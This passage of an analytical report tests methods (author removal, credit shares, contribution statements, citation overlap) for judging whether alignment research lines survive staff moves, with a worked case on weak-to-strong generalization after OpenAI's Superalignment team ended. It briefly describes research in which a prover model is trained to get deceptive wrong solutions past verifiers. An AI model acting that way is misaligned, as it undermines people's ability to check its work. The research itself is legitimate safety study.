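| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The citation rate for the recruits' patents rose by 0.0256, or 183%, and the rate for the matched patents rose by 0.0010, a difference of 0.0246. A difference-in-differences regression that also adjusted for patent age, calendar year and lasting differences between patents gave an estimate of 0.0283, which is 202% of the starting rate. This is fewer than three extra citations a year for every 100 patents.

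Before the move, the hiring firms already cited the recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the matched ones. Singh and Agrawal therefore built a second sample of 2,543 pairs with similar citation records, and used it to find out who was responsible for the rise:

| Citations counted | Rise per patent per year | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| All citations from the hiring firm | 0.0296 | 100% |
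| Excluding the recruit's own | 0.0161 | 54% |
| Excluding the recruit's and those of the recruit's collaborators | 0.0095 | 32% |

The recruits account for 46% of the rise, their collaborators for 22% and everyone else at the firm for 32%. The study counts a citation as the recruit's own if the recruit is one of the new patent's inventors, even if several colleagues worked on it too. A collaborator is anyone who had patented with the recruit before the year of the citation, which can include people the recruit met at the new firm. Part of the first two shares may therefore reflect ideas that spread within the firm, but only to people who worked directly with the recruit.

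Singh and Agrawal thought the recruits' share might shrink quickly as their colleagues learned the ideas, but it shrank slowly:

| Years after the move | Rise in all citations | Rise excluding the recruit's own | Recruit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.0378 | 0.0197 | 48% |
| 3–4 | 0.0348 | 0.0196 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 0.0326 | 0.0186 | 43% |
| 7–8 | 0.0125 | 0.0078 | 38% |
| 9–10 | 0.0157 | 0.0131 | 17% |

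The estimates for the last four years are imprecise. In the first six years, the recruits' share fell because they cited their old patents less, not because their colleagues cited those patents more. If alignment research is similar, an analyst who finds movers on most of the destination's early papers shouldn't assume that newcomers will soon take over.

The percentages themselves may not apply to alignment research, for several reasons. The study covers only patents with a single inventor, while alignment papers often have many authors. Inventors may be more attached to an idea they had alone, which would make "almost half" too high for a shared agenda. The old employer usually owns the patent, so the new employer may avoid the idea for legal reasons. Anyone can build on a published alignment paper without hiring its author, so people who have never worked with the movers may play a larger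 part in continuing the work.

Patent records also miss recruits who never patented again, such as an inventor who became a manager at the new firm and taught the method to others. Patent examiners add some of the citations, so not every citation shows that the inventors used the earlier idea.

The study also can't fully establish that hiring caused the rise. A firm that was already turning to a subject might hire an expert and start citing the expert's patents at the same time. Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. The closer matching excluded 36% of the recruits' patents, which tended to be the ones the hiring firm had cited more before the move. The study is a good reason to check how much of a line of alignment research depends on one person, but its results are a poor basis for predicting how much does.

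### Removing one author

The simplest check is to remove one author, drop every paper with that person's name on it, and count what remains. Without Dana, Lab B has one paper. The analyst should repeat this for each mover and report the lowest count. A second count covers the papers that have no mover at all among their authors. The two counts answer different questions, as three versions of Lab B's six papers show:

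| Who wrote Lab B's six papers | Fewest papers left after removing one mover | Papers with no mover | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is on five, and newcomers alone wrote the sixth | 1 | 1 | One person's work |
| Every paper has a mover, but no mover is on more than two | 4 | 0 | The old team's work |
| Two different movers are on one paper each, and newcomers alone wrote four | 5 | 4 | Work that the lab has taken up |

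In the second case, the line of research could continue if any one person left, but perhaps not if the whole group did. The third case is the only one with good evidence that Lab B would keep working on the problem without the movers.

The papers without movers can usefully be divided again by whether anyone who wrote them had previously written with a mover, as Singh and Agrawal did with citations. If a newcomer wrote two papers with Dana and then a third without her, the third shows that the newcomer can do the work at Lab B without Dana, but may have learned it from her. A paper by people who have never written with a mover is stronger evidence of wider adoption. This distinction is less useful in a small lab, where almost everyone may soon have written with everyone else.

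With six papers, one name can dominate by chance. Suppose each of the five movers independently has a 40% chance of being on any given paper. A particular mover then has about a 4% chance of being on at least five of the six, but the chance that at least one of the movers is on that many is about 19%. The result is more convincing if the same person also dominated the line at Lab A.

Removing an author also doesn't show what would have happened without them. If Dana was the seventh of ten authors on a paper, her colleagues might have finished it anyway. But if she had the idea and ran the experiments, they probably wouldn't have started it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to estimate how much each author contributed.

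### Dividing the credit for a paper

Fractional credit gives each of a paper's n authors a share of 1/n. A common alternative gives more to those listed first. In harmonic credit, the author in position k receives:

(1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders is a good test of both, because Gao and colleagues describe what each of its nine authors did. Four of them are enough to show the problem:

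| Author and position | Equal share | Harmonic share | Main contribution, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, 1st | 0.11 | 0.35 | Wrote the training code and ran most of the scaling and architecture experiments |
| Gabriel Goh, 4th | 0.11 | 0.09 | Suggested the TopK method and advised on it |
| Jan Leike, 8th | 0.11 | 0.04 | Managed and led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever |
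| Jeffrey Wu, 9th | 0.11 | 0.04 | Ran experiments, built tools and managed the core researchers |

If all authors receive equal credit, losing Leike counts as much as losing Gao. Leike left OpenAI, while Gao stayed and led the company's 2025 paper on sparse models. Harmonic credit gives the two men different shares, but it gives Wu the smallest share because he is listed last, even though the paper names him as a core research contributor. Wu may be last because he is senior. Some versions of position-based credit give the last author a larger share for that reason, but they would have to do so for every paper.

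Position-based credit is meaningless when authors are listed alphabetically. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's first paper on training strong models with weaker ones, lists the last seven of its 12 authors alphabetically. Leopold Aschenbrenner is sixth and Wu is twelfth, so harmonic credit gives Aschenbrenner twice as much as Wu. Both are among the paper's ten "primary authors", and their credit differs only because of the alphabetical order of their surnames.

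Seven names would fall into alphabetical order by chance only once in 5,040 times, but three names would do so once in six, so deliberate alphabetical ordering is hard to detect in short lists. Some lists also mix conventions. *Group Dynamics in Inquiry-based Labs* (2023), a study of student group work, lists its authors alphabetically except for the principal investigator, who has a separate place as "anchor author". They found the usual ordering inadequate and added a table of major and minor contributions.

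Equal-contribution notes correct for author order but can hide how the work was divided. Three people share first authorship of *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated research, but they had different jobs. Robert Lange led the project and wrote the core of the experiment code, Luca Grillotti led work on a tool called AutoIllustrate, and Yutaro Yamada led the preparation of a conference submission. If one of them moved to another lab, the part of the research most likely to move would depend on who left.

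Long author lists cause a third problem. Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) credits some of its authors with framing the paper, pretraining the model or building the reinforcement learning software, and credits all those it does not name with unpublished models, infrastructure or other work that made the experiments possible. Fractional credit gives a cluster engineer the same share as the person who designed the study. Long author lists also affect the tests above, because an engineer who is an author of every paper from a lab will seem indispensable to all of its research lines. They also make nearly everyone a past collaborator of the researchers who moved, which leaves few papers that could count as independent adoption.

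Splitting credit by employer has a similar weakness. A researcher at the University of Michigan initiated and led the project behind *Position* (Shen, Knearem and Ghosh, 2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI systems. A Google employee and a Microsoft employee each led a group of contributors. Fractional credit would assign part of the paper to each company, but this shows only that someone at each company took part, not that either company had adopted the subject.

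### Using contribution statements

Contribution statements are usually the best public evidence of who did what, and they can change how an analyst interprets a name. Goh is the 2024 paper's only link to the Circuits authors, and according to its contribution statement, he did not run the main experiments. But his idea, TopK, which keeps only the most active features and sets the rest to zero, became the paper's central method. His entry is one sentence long, while Gao's is a full paragraph, so the length of an entry is a poor measure of how important an idea was.

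An analyst can also apply the remove-one test to tasks instead of papers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, identifies its contributors by initials. A.K. co-led the project and helped implement seven of its eight metrics. Six of those seven had at least one other implementer, so only one metric would lose everyone who had implemented it if A.K. left. A.K. was clearly central, but colleagues had direct experience of most of the work and could perhaps have continued it.

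The result can differ when two leaders divide the work. JE and SK jointly led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which came out of the MATS fellowship program. JE ran the sparse autoencoder methods, while SK cleaned most of the datasets and ran the baseline methods. If a lab hired only SK, it would gain someone who knew the problem well but had less direct experience with sparse autoencoders. If continuity is defined as requiring both knowledge of the problem and experience with the method, this could determine whether the agenda counts as having continued.

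Contribution statements are less helpful when everyone is listed under every task. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a Google paper outside alignment, 30 people share the credit for system design, and many of them appear again under other tasks. CRediT, a widely used standard list of 14 roles from conceptualization to reviewing and editing, helps only partly. *Articulatory changes in speech following treatment for oral or oropharyngeal cancer* (2022), a plan for a medical review, assigns four of these roles to all seven authors. It assigns four others, including data curation and the first draft, to one person alone. The roles assigned to one person are the informative ones, although they describe planned work.

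Many papers have no contribution statement, and authors write their own, so the entries may reflect negotiation as much as the work each person did. For a small line of research, an analyst can code each author's role as idea, experiments, tools, management or advice, and use "unknown" when the paper doesn't specify one. If Dana supplied the ideas and ran the experiments for most of the papers at both labs, the line was probably hers. If she is on five papers but led only one, the remove-one test overstated her importance.

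### The people a byline leaves out

Individuals can also get too much credit, because removing authors one at a time can't measure how much the work depended on people who weren't listed as authors. Dana, for example, may have been able to do her research only because Lab A had engineers who kept its computers running and a manager who won her the budget.

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) acknowledges this kind of help more openly than most papers do. Tom Henighan managed the research cluster, Nicholas Joseph was central to building the system for training large models, and Andy Jones was central to building the one for generating text from them. Much of the company's technical staff also contributed to the training system. The research could depend on these people even if they did not work on the alignment problem itself.

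Other papers mention such help only in passing. Burns and colleagues thank OpenAI's Platform team and four named people, none of whom is an author, for help with infrastructure. In their statement, Gao and colleagues mention someone called Cathy, who helped look for safety-relevant features, and Carroll Wainwright, who contributed an idea and code. Neither is among the nine authors. If either had moved to another lab and continued this work, an analyst who started from the byline would have classed them as a newcomer.

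Researchers who leave a lab can't take everything their line of research needs. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on the internal activity of GPT-4, which outsiders cannot access. An author who left OpenAI could still use the method, but would need another large model and enough computing power to repeat the work at that scale. After a move, a researcher's papers may therefore stop for a year or turn to much smaller models, even though the person's interests are the same.

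Managers' contributions are the hardest to assess. Leike and Sutskever get a single line in the statement, which may be accurate for the experiments but doesn't show whether the project would have had staff and computing power without them. If a manager leaves and the researchers stay, papers may keep appearing until the existing projects are finished. An early remove-one test would then suggest that the manager hardly mattered, so the test is worth repeating once the lab has had time to start new projects.

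## A worked case: weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's Superalignment team

Training a strong AI model on a weaker model's labels is a good test case for these methods because it has a distinctive name, its own measure of success and a clear starting point. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out the approach in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and OpenAI dissolved the team five months later. Only one paper defines this line of research before the team left, which is too little for comparing yearly counts, so difference-in-differences is of no use here.

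### The idea and its first results

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. Burns and colleagues could not study that situation directly, so they put a small model in the person's place:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels.
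3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the gap between the two models that training on weak labels closes:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30 = 0.5 if the small model scores 60%, the large model could reach 90%, and training on weak labels gets the large model to 75%.

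The large models almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors. It was usually about 10% on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to a commercial product.

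Burns and colleagues distinguished weak-to-strong generalization from scalable oversight but called the two approaches complementary. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to improve the supervision itself, while those studying weak-to-strong generalization accept that the supervision is poor and try to get the strong model to do better than its supervisor. This distinction determines which later papers belong to the weak-to-strong line of research.

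### How the team ended

Jan Leike announced his resignation on May 14, 2024, right after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, said he was leaving, according to Fortune (2024). Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduces Leike's May 17 post, in which he gives May 16 as his last day at the company. Also on May 17, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun "weeks ago". The team therefore ended over a period that began some weeks before May 14 and closed on May 17.

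According to Quartz, OpenAI also told Wired that other research efforts would absorb the team's work. The statement names no project, so it is weak evidence about any particular line of research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, gave a similar account in August 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Two sources with opposite interests agree, so some related work probably continued through that summer.

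### Two papers from a team that no longer existed

OpenAI released two papers from the wider oversight program in the weeks after the dissolution. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) aimed to help people review code written by AI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then used human feedback to train a model to write critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

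In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small "verifier" models to judge whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. They also trained a larger "prover" model that wrote correct, convincing solutions in one role and tried to get wrong solutions past the verifier in the other. As training progressed, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at catching the deceptive ones.

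The footnotes name the "superalignment scalable oversight team" and the "Superalignment Games team", which were both part of the Superalignment team and cannot have continued after it ended. Searching OpenAI's papers for "superalignment" would therefore wrongly suggest that the Superalignment team was still active in July 2024.

Each paper lists all six of its authors under OpenAI. A footnote reading "Work done while at OpenAI" marks Leike in both papers, and Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda in the second. An analyst who took only the byline affiliations from a database would count Leike as still at OpenAI two months after he left.

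Much of the work on critiques must have come before the dissolution, because McAleese and colleagues spent several months collecting data. Writing continued after the team ended, since McAleese and colleagues list an access date of June 12, 2024 for one of their online references, and Kirchner and colleagues list May 20 for one of theirs. The two papers show that some people at OpenAI were still finishing the old program's work that summer, but they are poor evidence that anyone started new work. Both papers fall within the transition period whether it is set at three, six or twelve months.

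### Where the twelve authors went

Goldman's article named Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who had left by late August 2024. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists Kirchner's later employer in its byline. In the table, "not checked" marks people whose profiles and personal websites still need to be searched, so the information may be available.

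| Author of the 2023 paper | Status at OpenAI | Later employer | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Left by August 26, 2024 | Not checked | Goldman |
| Pavel Izmailov | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left by August 26, 2024 | Anthropic, by August 2026 | Goldman; Chen and colleagues |
| Bowen Baker | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Leo Gao | Still there in 2025 | None by then | OpenAI's 2025 paper on sparse models |
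| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Left before May 15, 2024, reportedly fired | Not checked | Fortune |
| Yining Chen | On an OpenAI byline in July 2024 | Not checked | Kirchner and colleagues |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Manas Joglekar | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Jan Leike | Last day May 16, 2024 | Anthropic, May 2024 | Popular Science; Leike's own announcement |
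| Ilya Sutskever | Resignation announced by May 14, 2024 | Not checked | Fortune |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left by August 26, 2024 | Not checked | Goldman |

Six of the twelve authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024, and Gao was still there the following year. Whether the other five left is unconfirmed, so the total number of departures could be anywhere from six to eleven. Only two of the six known to have left have a confirmed destination.

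Kirchner most likely left between July and August 26, 2024. A footnote in the July paper marks three of his co-authors as having left but not him, and Goldman's article of August 26 lists him among those who had left. He may have left earlier if the footnote was incomplete.

A database could also confuse two researchers named Chen. Yining Chen co-wrote the 2023 paper and the one on prover-verifier games, while Chen Yueh-Han is the first author of the 2026 paper. Many reference lists would shorten both names to "Y. Chen", and a database that merged them would wrongly record a move from OpenAI to Anthropic.

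### Finding later papers

A paper counts as part of this line of research if it addresses how to get good performance from a stronger model when only a weaker supervisor is available, and if its experiments train the stronger model with the weaker one's output. A paper that only cites Burns and colleagues does not count.

The candidates came from two arXiv searches. One used the 2023 paper's title and authors. The other covered 2026 and combined "automated weak-to-strong researcher", "Claude agents", "scalable oversight" and "performance gap recovered" with the names "Anthropic", "Wen", "Kirchner" and "Leike". Neither search systematically covered OpenAI's output after mid-2024 or Anthropic's between mid-2024 and April 2026, so the results are examples and can't support a reliable total for either company.

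The second search is also biased toward the verdict "continued by the same people". It included the names of two movers, so it was much more likely to find their papers than papers by newcomers.

The clearest candidate at Anthropic is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the company's Alignment Science blog. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, dates the study to April 14, 2026. Wen and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise PGR. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. The weak supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model about 4 billion.

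On a dataset of preferences between chat answers, two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on math (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). The second-best reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code.

Outside the two companies, the searches found *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), from the month the team ended, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The second cites at least four more papers on the subject, including *On weak-to-strong generalization and f-divergence* and *Incentivizing strong reasoning from weak supervision*. Work on the subject has clearly continued, but the papers' authors still need to be matched to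 employers.

### Author overlap

Comparing each author list with the twelve names on the 2023 paper gives:

| Publication | Organization and date | Authors | Shared with the 2023 paper | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Critics* | OpenAI, June 2024 | 6 | Leike | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 |
| *Prover-Verifier Games* | OpenAI, July 2024 | 6 | Kirchner, Chen, Leike | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | Anthropic, April 2026 | 5 | Kirchner, Leike | 2/15 ≈ 0.13 |
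| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate…* | Anthropic, August 2026 | 3 | Kirchner | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 |

The highest-scoring paper is on a different method and reports work from before the team broke up. The paper that best fits this line of research scores second. All the scores are also low because the author lists are short. A paper by six of the twelve original authors and nobody else would score only 0.5.

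The test is useful for Anthropic, where both 2026 publications include an author who moved from OpenAI. It provides almost no evidence about what happened at OpenAI after the departure, because Leike had already left when both OpenAI papers came out and Kirchner left soon afterward.

### Citations and shared references

Wen and colleagues build directly on the 2023 paper, which is a much stronger link than an ordinary citation. They use its basic method as a baseline and its measure as the score the agents try to raise, and they adapt its main diagram. Their background paragraph repeats part of that diagram's original caption almost word for word, including the phrase "the ultimate superalignment problem".

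A citation database might record none of the work at Anthropic. The study is a blog post without a reference list, so bibliographic coupling is also impossible. The best evidence that the line continued there comes from reading the post. However, formal papers have started to cite it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites both the post and the 2023 paper, which gives them their first co-citation link.

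The OpenAI papers have weaker connections to the 2023 paper. Kirchner and colleagues cite it once, for the hope that training on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them. McAleese and colleagues do not cite it, and they call OpenAI's 2022 work on critiques their closest predecessor.

At least seven of the 31 references in McAleese and colleagues' paper also appear in the 2023 paper, as do at least 11 of the references in Kirchner and colleagues' paper. This overlap is weak evidence of a close relationship, because most of the shared works are standard ones on human feedback and oversight, such as the proposal to have AI systems debate each other. Papers from almost any alignment team of the period would probably cite several of them.

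Automatic matching would get even these small numbers wrong. All three OpenAI papers cite the GPT-4 technical report, but one lists it under "OpenAI", one under "OpenAI Team" and one under its first author, Achiam. References to the 2023 paper also vary. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* cites it alongside a second item with the same main title and eight of the same authors, probably OpenAI's announcement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) dates the paper to 2024. An analyst has to merge these entries before counting citations.

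*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also shows why a citation count would overstate the number of successors. It cites the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues in a review of related work and describes its own contribution, a method for supervising AI agents while they are in use, as complementary. It draws on the 2023 paper to describe the field but does not continue that paper's research.

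### Coding the problem and the method

The table below comes from a single reading with the names visible, so there is no kappa to report, and a second reader might well disagree about the borderline cases.

| Publication | Problem | Method | Measure of success | On the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Critics* | People miss errors in AI output | Train a model to write critiques for them | Bugs caught; reviewers' preferences | No |
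| *Prover-Verifier Games* | People can't easily check AI solutions | Train a large model against small verifiers, using known answers | Correct solutions; people's accuracy in checking them | No, but close |
| *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | A weak supervisor has to train a stronger model | Have AI agents look for better ways to train on weak labels | PGR | Yes |
| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate…* | Models show known failures such as deception | Have AI agents look for training methods that score well on benchmarks | Share of the gap to a perfect score | No |

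*Prover-Verifier Games* is the hardest paper to classify. A small model helps to train a larger one, as in the 2023 paper, and the verifier could be a thousandth of the prover's size or less. But the training relies on correct answers, which the large model does not get in the 2023 set-up, and the goal is to make solutions easier to check. That makes it scalable oversight by the 2023 paper's distinction, and Kirchner and colleagues describe it the same way.

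The April 2026 study is hard to classify for a different reason: its main subject could be the agents rather than weak-to-strong generalization. Wen and colleagues open with the shortage of human researchers, not with weak supervision, so one could argue that weak-to-strong training was only a convenient test. However, Anthropic says it chose this problem because better weak-to-strong methods could help train automated researchers for tasks that are harder to grade.

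The technical details also point to real continuity. The agents worked mostly on predicting people's preferences between chat answers, a task close to the one where Burns and colleagues had the least success. One of the agents' best methods rewards the strong model for giving consistent answers when the order of two options changes. Burns and colleagues had listed consistency among the properties future work should use.

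One of the agents' methods did not transfer to a commercial system. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the blog post gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best, so anyone coding these publications should work from the full report.

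The August 2026 paper continues Anthropic's work on automated alignment research, a separate line that shares one earlier study with weak-to-strong generalization. The paper resembles a direct sequel to that study because Wen and Kirchner worked on both, AI agents again do the research, Anthropic says the new report builds on the earlier idea, and the score has the same form as PGR. But the new paper has no weak supervisor. The agents train small models to avoid ten known failures, and benchmarks measure the results. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they are measurable, and contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight.

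### Papers without movers

Anthropic has one qualifying publication, and two of its authors, Leike and Kirchner, are movers. Removing either one removes the paper, so the lowest count after removing one mover is zero. The number of papers without a mover is also zero. There is no evidence yet that anyone at Anthropic would work on the problem without them.

The author list may also overstate how much the researchers who moved from OpenAI contributed. Wen and Qiu share first authorship, Kirchner and Leike come last, and the post has no statement of who did what, including which two authors spent a week tuning the earlier methods. AI agents produced the winning ideas but are not listed as authors. Some of the research was done in Anthropic's fellowship program, and by August 2026 Wen's listed affiliation was the University of California, Berkeley. If the newcomers on this study were mostly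 fellows, the people with the most direct experience of it may not stay at Anthropic.

### What silence at OpenAI would be worth

The searches did not cover OpenAI's output after mid-2024, so they cannot show whether the company kept publishing on weak-to-strong generalization after that. It is worth working out, before searching that period, how strongly a lack of papers would suggest that the work had stopped.

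The Superalignment team existed for about ten months and published one paper setting out this line of research, a rate of 1.2 a year. One paper is a very poor basis for a rate, but it is the only one available. Suppose the six authors not known to have left by August 2024 all stayed and published at half that rate, 0.6 papers a year. If papers follow a Poisson process, the chance that they publish none is e^(−0.6) ≈ 55% over one year and e^(−1.2) ≈ 30% over two.

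With a starting probability of 50%, and a 95% chance that a stopped line would produce nothing, two empty years would give:

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 24%

That is well above the 10% needed for "ended", even though the calculation makes no allowance for secrecy. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. He is one former employee, and he left before the team ended, but if he is right, an empty record would be even weaker evidence that the work had stopped. A thorough search of OpenAI's papers is therefore worth doing mainly because it might show that the work continued.

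### The verdicts

| Organization | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cannot be told | High that the public evidence above does not support anything stronger |
| Anthropic | Continued by the same people | Fairly high that the line continued; low that "the same people" would survive a full search |
| Any other organization | Cannot be told | High until someone matches the papers' authors to employers |

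For OpenAI, the strongest contrary reading is that the line was "continued by the same people". The company said that other teams would absorb the work, Kokotajlo described remaining staff working on similar projects, and at least one of the twelve authors was still there in 2025. But none of these sources mentions training on weak labels, and Gao's 2025 paper was about interpretability. A single OpenAI paper from 2025 or 2026 on training a strong model with a weak one's labels would change the verdict. The verdict would also change if a current or former employee named the team that took over the project, or said that nobody did. The first step is to check the later publications of Izmailov, Baker, Chen, Ecoffet and Joglekar, and the second is to search the rest of OpenAI's output for papers by newcomers.

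For Anthropic, the best alternative classification is "changed into something else". On this reading, the researchers who moved there brought the old problem with them but turned it into a test for automated researchers, and by August 2026 Kirchner had moved on to other tests. This reading is reasonable, and it would be enough to adopt it if two blind readers coded the April study's problem as "too few human researchers". The classification above gives more weight to the experiments themselves, which trained strong models on weak labels and measured the result as Burns and colleagues had.

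Papers from the 23 months between Leike's departure and the April study could change the Anthropic verdict in another way. If newcomers wrote two qualifying papers without any of the twelve authors, only one paper in three would have a mover, and the verdict would become "continued by others". The line would then have better prospects at the company, because it would no longer depend on two people.
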